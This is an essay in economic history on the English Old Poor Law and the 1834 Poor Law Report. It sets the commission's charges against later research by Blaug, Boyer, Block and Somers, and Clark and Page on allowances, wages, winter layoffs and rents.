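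Some of the report's best evidence concerns men whom farmers refused to hire because they had money or property of their own. John Walford of Barley in Hertfordshire had saved about £100. His employer, Mr Nash of Royston, said that an overseer had forced him to dismiss Walford and another good worker and take on two paupers instead. Farmers in Barley then refused to hire Walford because he had too much money to claim relief. Sir Harry Verney, a Buckinghamshire magistrate, often had to find work himself for John Lines, a former soldier whom farmers turned away because he had a pension. William Williams, who had worked for a landholder in Kent, could not find a new job while he owned two cows, a sow and ten pigs.

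These witnesses knew the men personally and named them, and they blamed employers of their own class. The farmers also had a clear motive. They had to support an unemployed pauper through the rates, so hiring him saved them money, but they owed nothing to a man with savings. The complaint is a strong argument against relief that each parish paid for and gave only to people without property. A payment that did not depend on savings or fall on local employers would not have given farmers the same reason to turn away men with savings.

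Other complaints were just as specific. In December 1832 four young men at Eastbourne, who received between 12s. and 14s. a week from the parish, refused to thresh for a farmer at 2s. 6d. a day and a quart of ale. Six days of this hard work would have earned them 15s., which was 1s. to 3s. more than they got from the parish. Around Nottingham, stocking makers took home certificates of low wages, and their parishes added 4s. or 5s. a week. At Southwell some employers certified lower wages than they had paid, so that their men could claim more.

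The report's most alarming example was Cholesbury, a small parish in Buckinghamshire. Its poor rate raised over £99 in 1816 and £150 in 1831, and was on course to raise £367 in 1832 when collection stopped. Landlords had given up their rents, farmers had left and the rector had abandoned his land and tithes. The rector reported that the poor gathered outside his house one October morning to ask for advice and food. Senior and Chadwick argued that any parish where the poor rate drove out even one farmer was in danger of the same collapse, because each abandoned farm meant fewer jobs and fewer taxpayers. They admitted that they had found no other parish in this state.

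### The critics

The well-known economist J. R. McCulloch questioned early on whether the inquiry was objective. In 1926 the historian R. H. Tawney called the report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical".

Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who wrote the standard history of the poor laws, objected in more detail that the commission had not investigated how common destitution was or what caused it. Its members believed they already knew the causes from Malthus and the economists' theory of wages, so they looked for abuses of relief and gave little attention to lost work or low pay. The Webbs wrote that the active commissioners had begun with "an overwhelming intellectual prepossession" and made little effort to correct for it.

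The Webbs nevertheless thought the commissioners were substantially right about wage supplements. They also admired the scale of the report, which filled 26 volumes and more than 13,000 pages with its appendices and related papers. They considered it by far the largest social survey yet made. Block and Somers think this mixed verdict helped protect the report's reputation until the 1960s.

The economist Mark Blaug then went back to the returns in *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), a follow-up to his 1963 article, and concluded that the evidence did not support the main charges. He found no good sign that relief had made farm workers less efficient, lowered their wages, increased the population or reduced rents. He saw relief, which he called "a welfare state in miniature", mainly as a response to unemployment and very low pay in a countryside that was falling behind the rest of the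 economy.

Blaug reported that only 0.2 per cent of parishes paid anything for a labourer's first two children, and that even in those parishes the family usually had other children under ten. This conflicts with the report's picture of a single man who "has only to marry" to raise his income. Child allowances normally began several years after the wedding, so a young couple would have had to plan far ahead to marry for the money. Relief could still favour married men in other ways, such as higher winter pay.

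Blaug used the commission's own returns against it, relying on them for what overseers paid. Overseers were much better witnesses to those payments than to the character of the people who received them. He also found that the many reprints of the report had left out one of its supplements, which he had not known about when he wrote his first article.

Taylor (1969), in *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, accepted that Blaug had exposed serious weaknesses in the evidence, but thought he had claimed too much. The evidence behind the report filled twelve volumes, and Blaug had re-examined only the five that contained the rural answers. He had left out the assistant commissioners' reports, the replies from towns and three volumes of other material. Taylor also objected that Blaug's graphs of relief spending began in 1802, after most of the increase had already happened.

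Taylor's figures are also awkward for the commissioners. Spending increased tenfold between 1748–50 and 1813, but he saw no major trend in the sums parishes spent from then until 1834. The commissioners' own totals, reproduced in The Peel Web's *The burdens and evils associated with the existing Poor Laws*, were about £7.9 million for the year to March 1818 and £7.0 million for the year to March 1832. They could describe the burden as growing only by adjusting for the fall in prices, since the later sum bought more food. The adjustment was reasonable, because a farmer who sold corn at a lower price found the same tax harder to pay. But it means that falling prices, as well as the behaviour of the poor, had made relief more burdensome.

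### From report to statute

The report gave members of Parliament a self-interested reason to act. Most of them owned land, and Senior and Chadwick had told them that the cost of allowances ultimately fell on rents. The report also offered a compromise between the existing system and the abolition that Malthus and Ricardo wanted. Senior and Chadwick accepted that a civilised country could not let people starve, and looked for a way to help the destitute without attracting anyone else.

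The commissioners based their proposals on the principle of less eligibility. In the wording that The Peel Web reprints, a pauper's situation must never be "as eligible as the situation of the independent labourer of the lowest class". They argued that labourers would leave the worst-paid work for relief if relief was as good. They therefore proposed the workhouse test, under which able-bodied people and their families would get relief only inside a well-regulated workhouse. Officers would no longer have to judge whether an applicant was honest or had really looked for work, because only people with no alternative would accept.

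The bill met little resistance in Parliament. The Commons passed it at second reading by 319 votes to 20, according to FEE, an American free-market organisation. Such a majority needed both Tory and Whig votes, and the commission's membership had helped to build support.

Historians still disagree about who was mainly responsible for the 1834 Act. *Rethinking the Debates on the Poor Law in Early Nineteenth-Century England* (1994) cites work on the role of landowners, political economists, Tories influenced by Christian economics, and a group of Nottinghamshire reformers. These explanations are compatible, since landowners could use the economists' arguments as a respectable case for a reform that also protected their rents.

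The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 created a board of three Poor Law Commissioners, who were not under a minister's direct control. They could group parishes into unions, each with an elected board of guardians. They could also supervise the guardians, set the qualifications of paid officers and make general rules for relief. Chadwick became their secretary.

The Act did not abolish outdoor relief for able-bodied people. Parliament left that to the three commissioners, who had to issue orders to particular unions. Most rural parishes belonged to a union by 1839, but the commissioners met fierce opposition in the industrial north. An order of 1842 let certain unions relieve able-bodied men at home if the men worked in return. An order of 1844 prohibited outdoor relief to able-bodied men and women in the unions it covered, except in sickness or sudden need. Many unions found ways round such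 rules, partly because it cost more to keep a family in a workhouse than at home. Even so, real relief spending per head fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841.

The main parts of the reform differ in how well the commission's evidence supports them.

| Part of the reform | What the commission relied on | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| Unions with guardians and paid officers | Reports that employers, cottage owners and shopkeepers ran parish relief to suit themselves | Fairly well, since many witnesses criticised people of their own class |
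| A central board with power to make rules | The claim that abuses were growing steadily | Weakly on cost, because total spending was lower than in 1818 |
| Less eligibility | The reasoning that people leave work if relief pays as well | The incentive was real under a strict scale, but nobody measured how people responded |
| An end to outdoor relief for the able-bodied | Complaints that allowances had ruined labourers and encouraged early marriage | Poorly, because so few witnesses were on relief and Blaug's figures contradict the claim about marriage |

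The workhouse test also assumed that an able-bodied man who wanted work could find it. In a grain parish in January there might be no work at any wage. The test would then show that he was desperate, but it could not create a job.

The Act also did not remove the problem that John Walford had faced. Each parish within a union went on paying for its own settled poor until 1865, so farmers still had a reason to turn away a man with savings and hire one whom their parish would otherwise have to support.

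## Whether relief caused rural poverty or answered it

The royal commission argued that allowances had made labourers poor. The same facts would also fit the reverse account, that labourers lost work and income and parishes then spent more to support them. For more than a century most historians, including those who sympathised with the labourers, accepted some form of the commission's account. Block and Somers trace this agreement to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who thought that farmers had used allowances to push wages down. The Hammonds and the Webbs held similar views.

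### Blaug's comparison of counties

Mark Blaug rejected both versions in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), which preceded his study of the commission's returns. He used answers that a House of Commons committee on labourers' wages had collected in 1824 to find out where parishes had used allowances. He called the counties where parishes commonly paid part of a man's wages "Speenhamland counties" and compared them with the rest.

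The economic historian J. H. Clapham had named a few Speenhamland counties where wages fell between 1795 and 1824. Blaug replied that Clapham had left out eight where they rose: Buckinghamshire, Bedfordshire, Norfolk, Essex, Cambridgeshire, Northamptonshire, Warwickshire and Devon. These counties refute the claim that allowances always drove wages down, but they do not show that allowances had no effect. The index of English farm wages that Block and Somers reproduce was about a third higher in 1824 than in 1790, so a county's wages could rise and still fall behind wages elsewhere.

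Blaug's own explanation was surplus labour. He drew on 1950s economists who studied poor countries and described disguised unemployment, in which farms keep more people than they need and each produces little. Wages in such places can be too low for a man to eat properly, so he works badly. A supplement from the parish might make him a better worker.

Blaug found an early version of this idea in evidence that the economist Alfred Marshall gave to a royal commission in 1893. Marshall imagined a "Mad Emperor of China" who gave every English working man half a crown for nothing. He said most economists at the start of the century would have expected wages to fall, because people could afford to work for less. Economists of his own day expected wages to rise, because better-fed and better-educated workers would earn more, unless the gift also increased the population.

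Blaug also thought the payments too small to change behaviour much. Household budgets collected by the economic historians Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries, which Block and Somers cite, give this view some support, since relief provided almost none of the income of low-wage farming families in the 1790s and 8 per cent of it between 1821 and 1840. But these averages include families that received no relief. Under the Berkshire scale, a man earning 6s. a week with a wife and three children would have received a third of his income from the parish even when the loaf cost only a shilling. The payments were too small to explain a general collapse of rural life, but they could have mattered a great deal to particular families.

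Taylor had complained that Blaug's graphs started in 1802, after most of the rise in spending. Boyer gives county figures for relief per head of population that start earlier, so comparing them avoids this problem. The amounts in the table are in shillings a year.

| County | 1783–85 | 1802–03 | 1812 | 1831 | Land in arable farming, c. 1836 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 11.5 | 22.6 | 33.1 | 19.3 | 44% |
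| Berkshire | 8.7 | 15.1 | 27.1 | 15.8 | 59% |
| Suffolk | 7.4 | 11.4 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 70% |
| Durham | 2.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 55% |
| Lancashire | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 27% |
| England and Wales | 4.1 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 48% |

Relief per head rose by 120 per cent across England and Wales between 1783–85 and 1802–03, the period in which magistrates brought in the first famous scales. In Durham, where the old and disabled made up a much larger share of the people on relief, it rose by 134 per cent. It rose by only 74 per cent in Berkshire and 33 per cent in Essex, though Oxfordshire, where magistrates also guaranteed incomes, was close to Durham at 129 per cent. Durham started from a very low level, and Berkshire's increase was larger in shillings. Even so, if the scales had been the main cause of the growth, spending should have risen fastest in the counties best known for them.

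### How many parishes used a scale

In 1943 the labour historian G. D. H. Cole read a draft of Karl Polanyi's history of market society, *The Great Transformation*, and warned him that he had treated Speenhamland as "much more universal than it was". Local research later supported Cole. Mark Neuman studied sixteen parishes in Berkshire, Speenhamland's home county, and, according to Block and Somers, found none that used the Speenhamland scale in the years up to 1834. Taylor, who cites Neuman's 1967 dissertation, agreed that the system had not spread widely even there, but added that some Berkshire parishes certainly had scales of some kind and that historians did not yet know enough to generalise about them.

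Neighbouring Oxfordshire had many scales. Newbold's (1995) thesis on the county's rural parishes, *The geography of poor relief expenditure*, lists scales at Bletchingdon in November 1795, Pyrton in March 1796, Souldern in November 1799 and Cropredy in February 1800. The Banbury magistrates issued two within a month in the autumn of 1812. Almost all of these dates fall in years when bread was expensive. A second group of Oxfordshire scales, at Standlake, Finmere, Claydon and elsewhere, dates from the 1820s and early 1830s. Neuman's finding and Newbold's list are compatible if parishes often adopted scales but seldom kept them for long.

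Some parishes had also supplemented wages before 1795. Pyrton paid weekly family allowances by a scale in the early 1790s. In Worcestershire, according to *Agricultural Labourers and the Old Poor Law in Worcestershire 1790-1829*, the vestry of Inkberrow was making up labourers' pay from the poor rate by 1774 because the parish was so poor, while the prosperous parish of Elmley Lovett had only 11 to 15 people on weekly parish pay in the 1780s and 1790s. Inkberrow's supplements cannot have been copied from the Berkshire magistrates, and the contrast with Elmley Lovett fits Blaug's view that poverty came before relief.

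However, parishes could pay allowances without using a bread scale. In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law, 1750–1850*, Boyer concludes that most parishes in the rural south began to give outdoor relief to unemployed and underemployed labourers in the last third of the eighteenth century. The historian Karel Williams, whose counts Newbold reports, found that parishes in half of the agricultural counties paid wages from the rates in 1824, and that the practice had almost disappeared by 1832. Child allowances were almost universal in 1824 and still common in 1832. Newbold objects that many of the 1824 answers covered a whole district of a county, while the 1832 answers came from single parishes. One parish with the practice could therefore have put its entire district on the 1824 list, so the change in method may explain some of the apparent decline.

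Block and Somers use the name Speenhamland only for the bread scale, and argue that the scale was too rare and brief to have ruined the countryside. This is a good answer to critics who blame the scale's 100 per cent taper, but a weaker one to Malthus, who objected to child allowances, or to the commissioners, who condemned every kind of relief to the able-bodied.

### Relief when bread was dear

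Bread prices explain most of what parishes did before 1813. The historian Roger Wells, cited in the Worcestershire study, dates two grain crises to December 1794 to August 1796 and November 1799 to September 1801. A third came in 1812. Block and Somers, who date the second crisis to 1802–03, attribute each crisis to two bad harvests in a row while the war restricted imports. Poor families switched from wheat to coarser grains, which pushed up the price of those too.

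On this account a bread scale was a sensible emergency measure. It let parishes feed people without changing wages, and the payments would stop once prices fell and an ordinary wage again bought enough bread. That is correct for small families. But a larger family, like that of the man on 6s. with three children, could remain entitled in a normal year, so its payments ended only if the magistrates withdrew the scale or the farmers raised wages.

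D. A. Baugh studied relief spending in more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex and found that it closely followed the price of wheat. Spending rose and fell in much the same way in parishes with and without a scale. Those without one bought grain to distribute to households, or relied on farmers who sold wheat to their workers below the market price. Thomas Sokoll found the same pattern in Ardleigh, an Essex village that had no scale in these years. Its spending moved in parallel with that of the other Essex farming parishes Baugh had studied.

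These parishes lay in the same region and faced the same prices, so comparing them is fairly reliable. The comparison shows that the scale itself made little difference to what a parish spent. Because the parishes without a scale were helping working families by other means, it cannot show what would have happened without any such relief.

Baugh's and Sokoll's findings bear more directly on the 1834 report's claim that generous allowances "excite the most extravagant expectations", so that people who received some relief always demanded more. If so, relief would have stayed high after each crisis, but in these parishes it fell almost as soon as wheat prices did. The national totals are consistent with this. Parishes spent more money because food cost more. According to Boyer, their spending rose by 56 per cent between 1803 and 1813, but after allowing for prices and population the relief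 was worth 8 per cent less per head.

### The slump after 1813

The pattern changed when wheat prices collapsed. Nominal spending on relief was 18 per cent higher in the year to March 1818 than five years earlier, even though cheaper bread should have reduced the need for it. Relief per head rose by 27 per cent in real terms.

Farm incomes had fallen along with the price of grain. Wages fell too, but less than prices, so labour became more expensive relative to what farmers sold. Some farmers gave up. Others employed fewer men all year round, especially in winter. Those who could afford threshing machines bought them to replace threshing by hand, which had provided as much as a quarter of the year's work on a wheat farm. Labourers who kept their jobs could be better off than before, while others went months without a wage.

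After 1813, parishes therefore used scales mostly to set how much an unemployed man should receive for a family of a given size, whereas during the war they had mostly used them to supplement the pay of men in work. Relief spending was often two or three times as high in winter as in spring or summer. In one Kent parish in the 1830s, 60 per cent of the farm labourers and small farmers needed relief in winter.

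Ardleigh adopted its first formal scale in September 1823, when bread was much cheaper than in the war years, and another in 1831. By then economists had been attacking allowances for a generation. Block and Somers take this as evidence that the parish's officers ignored the economists' arguments and looked for a practical way to handle unemployment. Boyer's work suggests that the farmers who controlled most vestries had another motive, since they needed enough men nearby for the harvest and other ratepayers shared the cost of supporting those men in winter.

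The labour surplus Blaug described is easiest to see in this period. According to his 1963 article, the new Poor Law authorities arranged for about 5,000 workers to move to the northern factory districts between 1835 and 1837, and another 6,500 people emigrated overseas under the Poor Law. About half of each group came from the grain counties of Norfolk and Suffolk.

### Deflation and the return to gold

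Block and Somers blame government policy for much of this slump. During the war Britain had suspended the right to exchange banknotes for gold, and prices had risen sharply. From 1810 Ricardo argued that the notes had caused the inflation and that Britain should restore the pound to its pre-war value in gold. In May 1819 Parliament passed an Act to do so within two years.

The pound could return to its old, higher value only if prices fell. Falling prices meant farmers earned less for each bushel of wheat, while any debt or rent fixed in pounds stayed the same. Banks were failing and credit was scarce. Block and Somers argue that restoring the pound's old value prolonged the depression, pushed farmers to cut jobs and buy machines, and forced the countryside to absorb in twenty years a change that might have taken forty. The commission of 1832 then blamed the labourers. Block and Somers think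 the story of ruinous allowances protected the economists' reputation by hiding the failure of their first major policy.

Wheat prices fell in 1813 and 1814, and 240 country banks stopped payment between 1814 and 1816. Block and Somers say that the authorities began to prepare for the return to gold only in 1816 and 1817, when falling prices had already brought the pound closer to its old value. The return to gold therefore cannot have started the slump, though it could have prolonged it.

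Relief spending is an imperfect guide to rural hardship after the Act that restored gold. The highest total before 1834 in Boyer's series is for the year to March 1818, fourteen months before that Act. By 1826, about five years after the return to gold, the total had fallen by a quarter and real relief per head was back at its 1813 level. The total rose again by 1831 but stayed below its peak. If gold had kept the countryside under constant pressure, relief should have stayed high. But the Acts of 1818 and 1819 had given parishes new ways to refuse applicants, so spending could have fallen while many people were still out of work.

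Wheat would probably have become cheaper under any currency, because peace reopened trade and English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834. The return to gold also cannot explain why Sussex spent more than four times as much per head on relief as Lancashire in 1831, since both used the same pound. Grain farmers were more exposed to falling prices than most employers, and Blaug cites a 1939 study by G. E. Fussell and M. Compton which found that grain districts suffered most after the war. But this means the region was in distress because it depended on grain, and the currency made that distress worse.

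Block and Somers accept that the south would have had too many workers under any policy. Most economic historians agree that the return to gold lowered prices, so it probably deepened the slump after 1819. But Block and Somers do not separate its effect on wheat prices from the effects of peace and larger harvests, so how much of the unemployment it caused is unknown.

### Why the south-east kept spending

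The commissioners were right that heavy spending in the south had become permanent. Every south-eastern county in Boyer's figures spent more per head than the national average in all four periods, from the 1780s to 1831. Suffolk spent almost as much in 1831 as in 1812, although bread was far cheaper. Emergency relief after bad harvests cannot explain a gap that lasted half a century.

In 1783–85, before the Berkshire magistrates met, Sussex already spent more than three times as much per head on relief as Lancashire. Boyer offered an economic explanation in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England* (1986), which modelled differences between parishes in relief per head, labourers' yearly wage income and unemployment. Relief depended on the crops a parish grew, the political power of the farmers who hired labour, the distance from London and the work available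 in cottage industry. He concluded that the results supported the revisionists and contradicted the 1834 report.

*An Economic Model of the English Poor Law*, a chapter of George Boyer's book, links regional differences in relief to the seasonal demand for farm labour. Grain farmers in the south and east could lay men off in winter and leave the parish to support them. Livestock farmers in the south-west and north needed their men all year, so they had less use for relief.

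The historian Steven King disagrees. According to Boyer, King thinks that the north and south had "very different welfare cultures", among both the poor and the officials who relieved them. Some county figures support his view. Durham had a larger share of arable land than Sussex, yet in 1831 it spent about a third as much per head on relief. Grain farming alone therefore cannot explain the difference, although far fewer of Durham's people worked in farming, and labourers there had a better chance of finding other work.

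Pensions are a useful check because these regular weekly payments had little to do with the farming year. Dryburgh (2003), in *'Individual, Illegal, and Unjust Purposes'*, calculates that the Lancashire town of Bolton paid an average of 2s. 1d. a week in the early 1820s. New Forest parishes, in the south, paid about 2s. 9d. in 1834. Lower living costs do not seem to justify Bolton's smaller sum, since an 1833 survey of Lancashire weavers' households put the minimum cost of living at 2s. 6d. a head. Northern officials apparently expected paupers to get more of their income elsewhere.

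Differences in counties' relief spending depended more on how many people they relieved than on how much each received, at least in 1802–03. Annual spending per recipient was about 75s. in Berkshire and 76s. in Northumberland, with 69s. in Suffolk and 70s. in Durham. Berkshire spent more per head of population because it relieved 20 per cent of its people, compared with 9 per cent in Northumberland. The similar averages do not prove that officials were equally generous, because more of the northern recipients were old or disabled and needed help all year. They also do not show whether Berkshire relieved more people because more were poor or because its officers refused fewer.

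Blaug also considered, but did not test, whether the size of parishes rather than the needs of their people explained part of the south's higher relief spending. The 1834 report had claimed that small parishes were more generous because magistrates knew the labourers personally. Most of the 1,000 parishes with fewer than fifty inhabitants, and most of the 6,000 with fewer than three hundred, were in the rural south.

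Newbold found that the generosity of payments varied markedly among four parishes in Oxfordshire (Cropredy, Pyrton, Spelsbury and Stoke Lyne), so a high relief bill did not always mean more unemployment or deeper poverty. This supports the older view to the extent that local decisions, as well as local hardship, determined what parishes spent. It does not support the commission's further claim that generous relief created the hardship. Testing that claim would require knowing how families' incomes changed after a parish became more or less generous, which parish accounts seldom record. French (2014) points out in *An irrevocable shift* that it is still hard to establish how much a person received from the parish each week from all sources, or how that changed over a lifetime.

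## Whether allowances lowered wages, and who paid for them

A parish could spend heavily on allowances without making its labourers better off. If a farmer cut a man's pay by a shilling and the overseer added a shilling, the family had the same income and the farmer had a shilling more. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up better or worse off because of a tax or payment. Labourers, the farmers who hired them and the landowners who rented out the farms could all have gained from allowances. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, who paid the poor rate but employed nobody, could only have gained indirectly.

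### How farmers could pass on the cost of labour

In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Engels argued that rural wages had sunk to the minimum because there were too many labourers for the jobs. He wrote that farmers had stopped lodging workers on the farm all year and hired them by the day, while threshing machines and the labour of women and children put men out of work. Engels thought relief then pushed wages lower still, because farmers "forced the largest possible number of labourers to claim relief". Marx later made a similar charge, that farmers and landlords paid less than the bare minimum and left the parish to supply the rest.

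The Hammonds gave the fullest version of this argument, and Frank Wilkinson's *The Theory and Practice of Wage Subsidisation* (2001) relies heavily on their book in describing the process. During the war, allowances protected families from high prices but also weakened the pressure for higher pay, so labourers did not share in farming's profits. When the boom ended, men on allowances could accept lower pay than men without them, and farmers preferred the cheaper men. Independent labourers then had to accept lower pay or apply for parish relief. A man with a little land had to sell it before he could get relief.

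When some farmers cut wages, others had to follow, because a farmer who went on paying a full wage had higher costs than his neighbours and still paid the rates that subsidised them. As more families qualified for allowances, the rates rose and parishes reduced the allowances. According to Wilkinson, the guarantee for a family of four fell from 7.5 gallon loaves in the Speenhamland scale to 5 by 1830.

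A farmer's poor rates depended on the value of his property, while his savings on wages depended on how many men he hired. Large grain farmers with many labourers therefore gained most, and a farmer who relied on his own family's labour helped pay the wages of his competitors' labourers.

The Hammonds relied mainly on an 1824 Commons committee, which reported much higher wages in the north, where allowances were less common. But northern farmers had to compete with factories for workers. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that allowances lowered wages. Boyer cites county figures in which southern real wages fell by about a fifth before 1795, stayed roughly constant until 1824, and by 1832 were about 10 per cent above their 1770 level. Northern real wages were about 50 per cent higher in the 1820s than in 1770. The gap widened after 1795 because northern pay rose. Allowances could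 still have held southern pay back, since many parishes paid them before 1795, but wages did not collapse when the bread scales spread.

### Whether farmers had to compete for workers

The cost-shifting argument assumes that farmers could cut pay without losing their workers. Critics reply that a farmer who paid less than his neighbours would have kept only the workers nobody else wanted. Boyer similarly argues in an Econlib article that, over the year, farmers had to pay enough to stop labourers from leaving for other farms or for towns.

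A bread scale weakened this competition, because a father's allowance fell by a shilling for every extra shilling he earned. In 1832–33 a labourer with three children at Stradbroke in Suffolk was entitled to 12s. 3d. a week, and the usual wage was 8s. Another farmer would have had to offer him more than 4s. 3d. extra before his family gained anything. At Ash in Kent a family of the same size was entitled to only 9s., and the wage was 14s. 3d., so the scale did not stop farmers from bidding for the father.

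These two parishes are among the 261 that the economists Gregory Clark and Marianne Page used in their working paper *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2008). In 81 of them, a family with three young children was guaranteed an income at least as high as the wage outside harvest. In the other 180, such a family kept at least part of any rise in pay. Single men would normally have kept all of it in almost every parish, so a farmer who cut everyone's pay would have risked losing his single men first.

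Farmers could also have had good reason to leave wages alone even if they had no plan to push them down. In an early draft of *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* (2000), Clark and Page imagined a parish where a man's work in winter was worth 7s. a week and the magistrates guaranteed a family of five 8s. Suppose that a farmer there employs ten men, four of them with such families, and pays half the poor rate. The parish adds 1s. for each of the four, so the farmer's share is 2s. a week. Raising everyone's pay to 9s., so that the fathers again had something to gain from their work, would cost him 20s. a week and save him 2s. in rates. He would therefore raise wages only if careless work was costing him more than 18s. a week.

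In this example the farmer pays what the work is worth. The allowance leaves the wage unchanged but removes much of the reason to raise it. Someone looking only at the parish accounts could not tell this case from a deliberate wage cut.

### Laying men off for the winter

Boyer's explanation depends on layoffs more than wage cuts. To secure workers for the harvest, a grain farmer could hire them for the whole year or pay harvest wages high enough to support their families until spring. Either way, he bore the full cost. He could also hire by the day and let the parish support the men when there was no work, so that other ratepayers shared the cost of keeping the harvest workforce in the village.

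Farmers needed control of the vestry to do this, and the voting rules helped them. Gilbert's Act had introduced votes weighted by property, and an Act of 1818 gave the largest occupiers up to six votes each.

The size of the subsidy to farmers who hired labour depended on how much of the poor rate other people paid. Boyer (1986), in *The Poor Law, Migration, and Economic Growth*, put other people's share at a fifth. He also checked a higher figure against an assessment from Terling in Essex, where occupiers of property worth less than £50 a year paid 32.8 per cent of the rate in 1801. Even if none of these occupiers hired labour, the farmers who hired labour would have paid about two-thirds.

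Suppose a labourer will move to a town unless he has 10s. a week all year, and the farm has little work for him during sixteen weeks of winter. Keeping him on for those weeks costs £8 in wages. If the farmers lay him off and the parish pays him 10s. a week, they pay only their share of that £8 through the rates, but they lose whatever he would have produced. If their share is *s*, a layoff saves them money when a week of his winter work is worth less than (1 − *s*) × 10s.

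| Farmers' share of the poor rate | Other ratepayers' contribution over the winter | A layoff saves money if a week's work is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing, so it never does |
| 80% | £1 12s. | 2s. |
| Two-thirds | £2 13s. 4d. | 3s. 4d. |
| 60% | £3 4s. | 4s. |

The last row fits a parish with a wealthy tithe owner. Tithes were a charge on farm produce, owed to the clergy or to laymen who had acquired them. Tithe owners paid poor rates on this income but seldom hired labourers. Clark and Page report in their 2000 draft that tithes made up 25 to 40 per cent of property income in some parishes.

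The labourer receives £26 a year in every row, so on this account relief lowered what farmers paid him but not his income. The subsidy was fairly small, since farmers with an 80 per cent share paid 16s. of every £1 of relief themselves. Layoffs therefore made sense only where winter work was worth very little, as on grain farms but not on livestock farms. In practice unemployment pay was usually lower than a wage, so farmers would have had to make up the difference in summer, which left less of the cost to share.

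Clark and Page point out that Boyer's model assumes a single farmer who hires labour in each parish. With several farmers, each has a stronger reason to lay men off. If five equal farmers together pay 80 per cent of the poor rate, each pays only 16 per cent of the cost of supporting a man he lays off. He gains from the layoff whenever the man's work is worth less than about 8s. 5d. a week, though the other four farmers then have to help support the man. Farmers acting separately could therefore have left useful winter work undone.

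A labour rate, which charged employers who did not take on their share of the unemployed, was one way to stop this. But it also put costs on other people, and Clark observes in his lecture notes *The Problem of the Poor in Nineteenth Century Europe* (2001) that it worked against small occupiers and tithe owners.

Ardleigh in Essex had the pattern of unemployment that Boyer's model predicts. At least 22 per cent of its men aged 15 to 59 received unemployment pay at some point in 1821. The figure shows that farmers relied on the parish to support their workforce, but not whether they would have kept more men on without parish relief. In his 1986 article, Boyer suggests that if relief replaced wages, the saving may have left farmers with more to invest, which would have helped economic growth.

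### What rents should have done after 1834

The 1834 Act made it possible to test these accounts, because it cut relief sharply in some parishes and hardly at all in others. Clark and Page compared 2,803 parishes and townships before and after the reform. Where relief had been below £0.60 (12s.) a head in 1829–33, the average fell only from £0.42 to £0.40 by 1838–41. Where relief had been higher, the average fell from £1.07 to £0.68. They infer that low-spending parishes had mainly supported the old and orphans, while high-spending ones had also supplemented wages.

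They then looked at land rents. A tenant farmer could offer his landlord whatever remained after paying wages, rates and other costs and keeping enough to live on. Competition between tenants would eventually pass most of any lasting saving to the landlord. The three accounts of relief therefore imply different changes in rent.

| Account | What happens when relief falls by £1 | Expected change in rent |
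|---|---|---|
| Royal commission | Rates fall by £1, labourers work harder and owners invest more | A rise of more than £1 |
| Blaug | Rates fall by £1 and the poor lose £1 | A rise of £1 |
| Boyer | Rates fall by £1, but farmers pay £1 more in wages | A small fall |

The commission based its prediction partly on the poor rate's effect on investment. Clark compares two Bedfordshire parishes, three miles apart, where the poor rate in 1815 was 4 per cent and 41 per cent of rental value. If drainage or a new barn had to return 5 per cent to be worthwhile in the first parish, it had to return 6.8 per cent in the second. Cutting the rate should have encouraged such improvements and so raised rents by more than the tax saved.

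In Boyer's account, cutting relief lowers rents because other ratepayers stop contributing. If farmers had paid 80 per cent of the rates, each £1 cut from relief would have saved them 16s. in rates but added £1 to their wage bill, so they could have afforded 4s. less in rent.

### What Clark and Page found

Clark and Page measured rents in 1842 from tax valuations of whole parishes, and added tithes. No such valuation existed for the years just before the reform, so they estimated earlier rents from 5,739 individual plots let between 1820 and 1834. This gave them before-and-after figures for 2,207 rural parishes.

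Relief cuts and higher rents could appear together even if neither caused the other. If a nearby town was growing, its employers would hire labourers away from the parish, reducing the need for relief, and its demand for food would raise rents. Clark and Page therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts the cut but should not otherwise affect rents. Their instrument was each parish's relief spending in 1829–33, before the reform. The table gives the change in rent for each £1 cut from the poor rate, with the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, in brackets.

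| Measure of the cut | No controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cut | Rise of £0.15 (0.24) | Fall of £0.30 (0.27) |
| Cut predicted from earlier spending | Rise of £1.04 (0.29) | Rise of £0.25 (0.33) |

Clark and Page prefer the £0.25 figure. If wages were the only other thing that changed, farmers would have replaced roughly £0.75 of every £1 of lost relief with higher pay. They conclude that the payments cut after 1834 had mostly subsidized wages.

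The estimate is much less precise than this conclusion suggests. Their table marks the £0.25 as statistically significant, but its standard error is larger than the estimate. The usual 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about £0.39 to a rise of about £0.89. This range narrowly excludes Blaug's £1 and includes the small fall that Boyer's model predicts.

The result also depends heavily on the controls, which were population density, the share of men who worked on farms, the change in common land, and a separate adjustment for each county. Without them, a £1 cut raised rents by £1.04, almost exactly what Blaug's account implies. Clark and Page added all the controls at once, so their table does not show how much of the change came from the county adjustments.

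Relief had been highest in the south-east, so without controls for county the estimate largely compares that region with the rest of England. Anything else that raised south-eastern rents between the 1820s and 1842 would then look like an effect of the reform. With the controls, Clark and Page compare high- and low-spending parishes in the same county, which is fairer. But this also discards much of the variation in relief, so errors in measuring each parish matter more.

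Those errors could be large. A few rented plots are a poor guide to the value of a whole parish, and parish rents in 1842 explain only 13 per cent of the variation in the earlier plot rents. Clark and Page treat the effect of common land on rents, one of their controls, as already known. They expected a figure of about −0.18 from earlier work on enclosure but got −0.39, which is a reason for caution about their other results.

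The instrument also needs defending, because it is valid only if earlier relief spending did not affect later rents in any other way. The published version, *Welfare reform, 1834* (Clark and Page 2019), argues that local tastes for welfare largely determined relief and had no direct connection with later changes in rents. That is plausible for neighbouring parishes under different magistrates. It is less plausible if one parish spent more because it had more unemployed men, since the same economic weakness could have affected its rents for years.

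The 2019 article uses the same 2,207 parishes but adjusts the earlier rents for plot size, because small plots cost more per acre. It reports no evidence of the social costs that critics blamed on the Old Poor Law.

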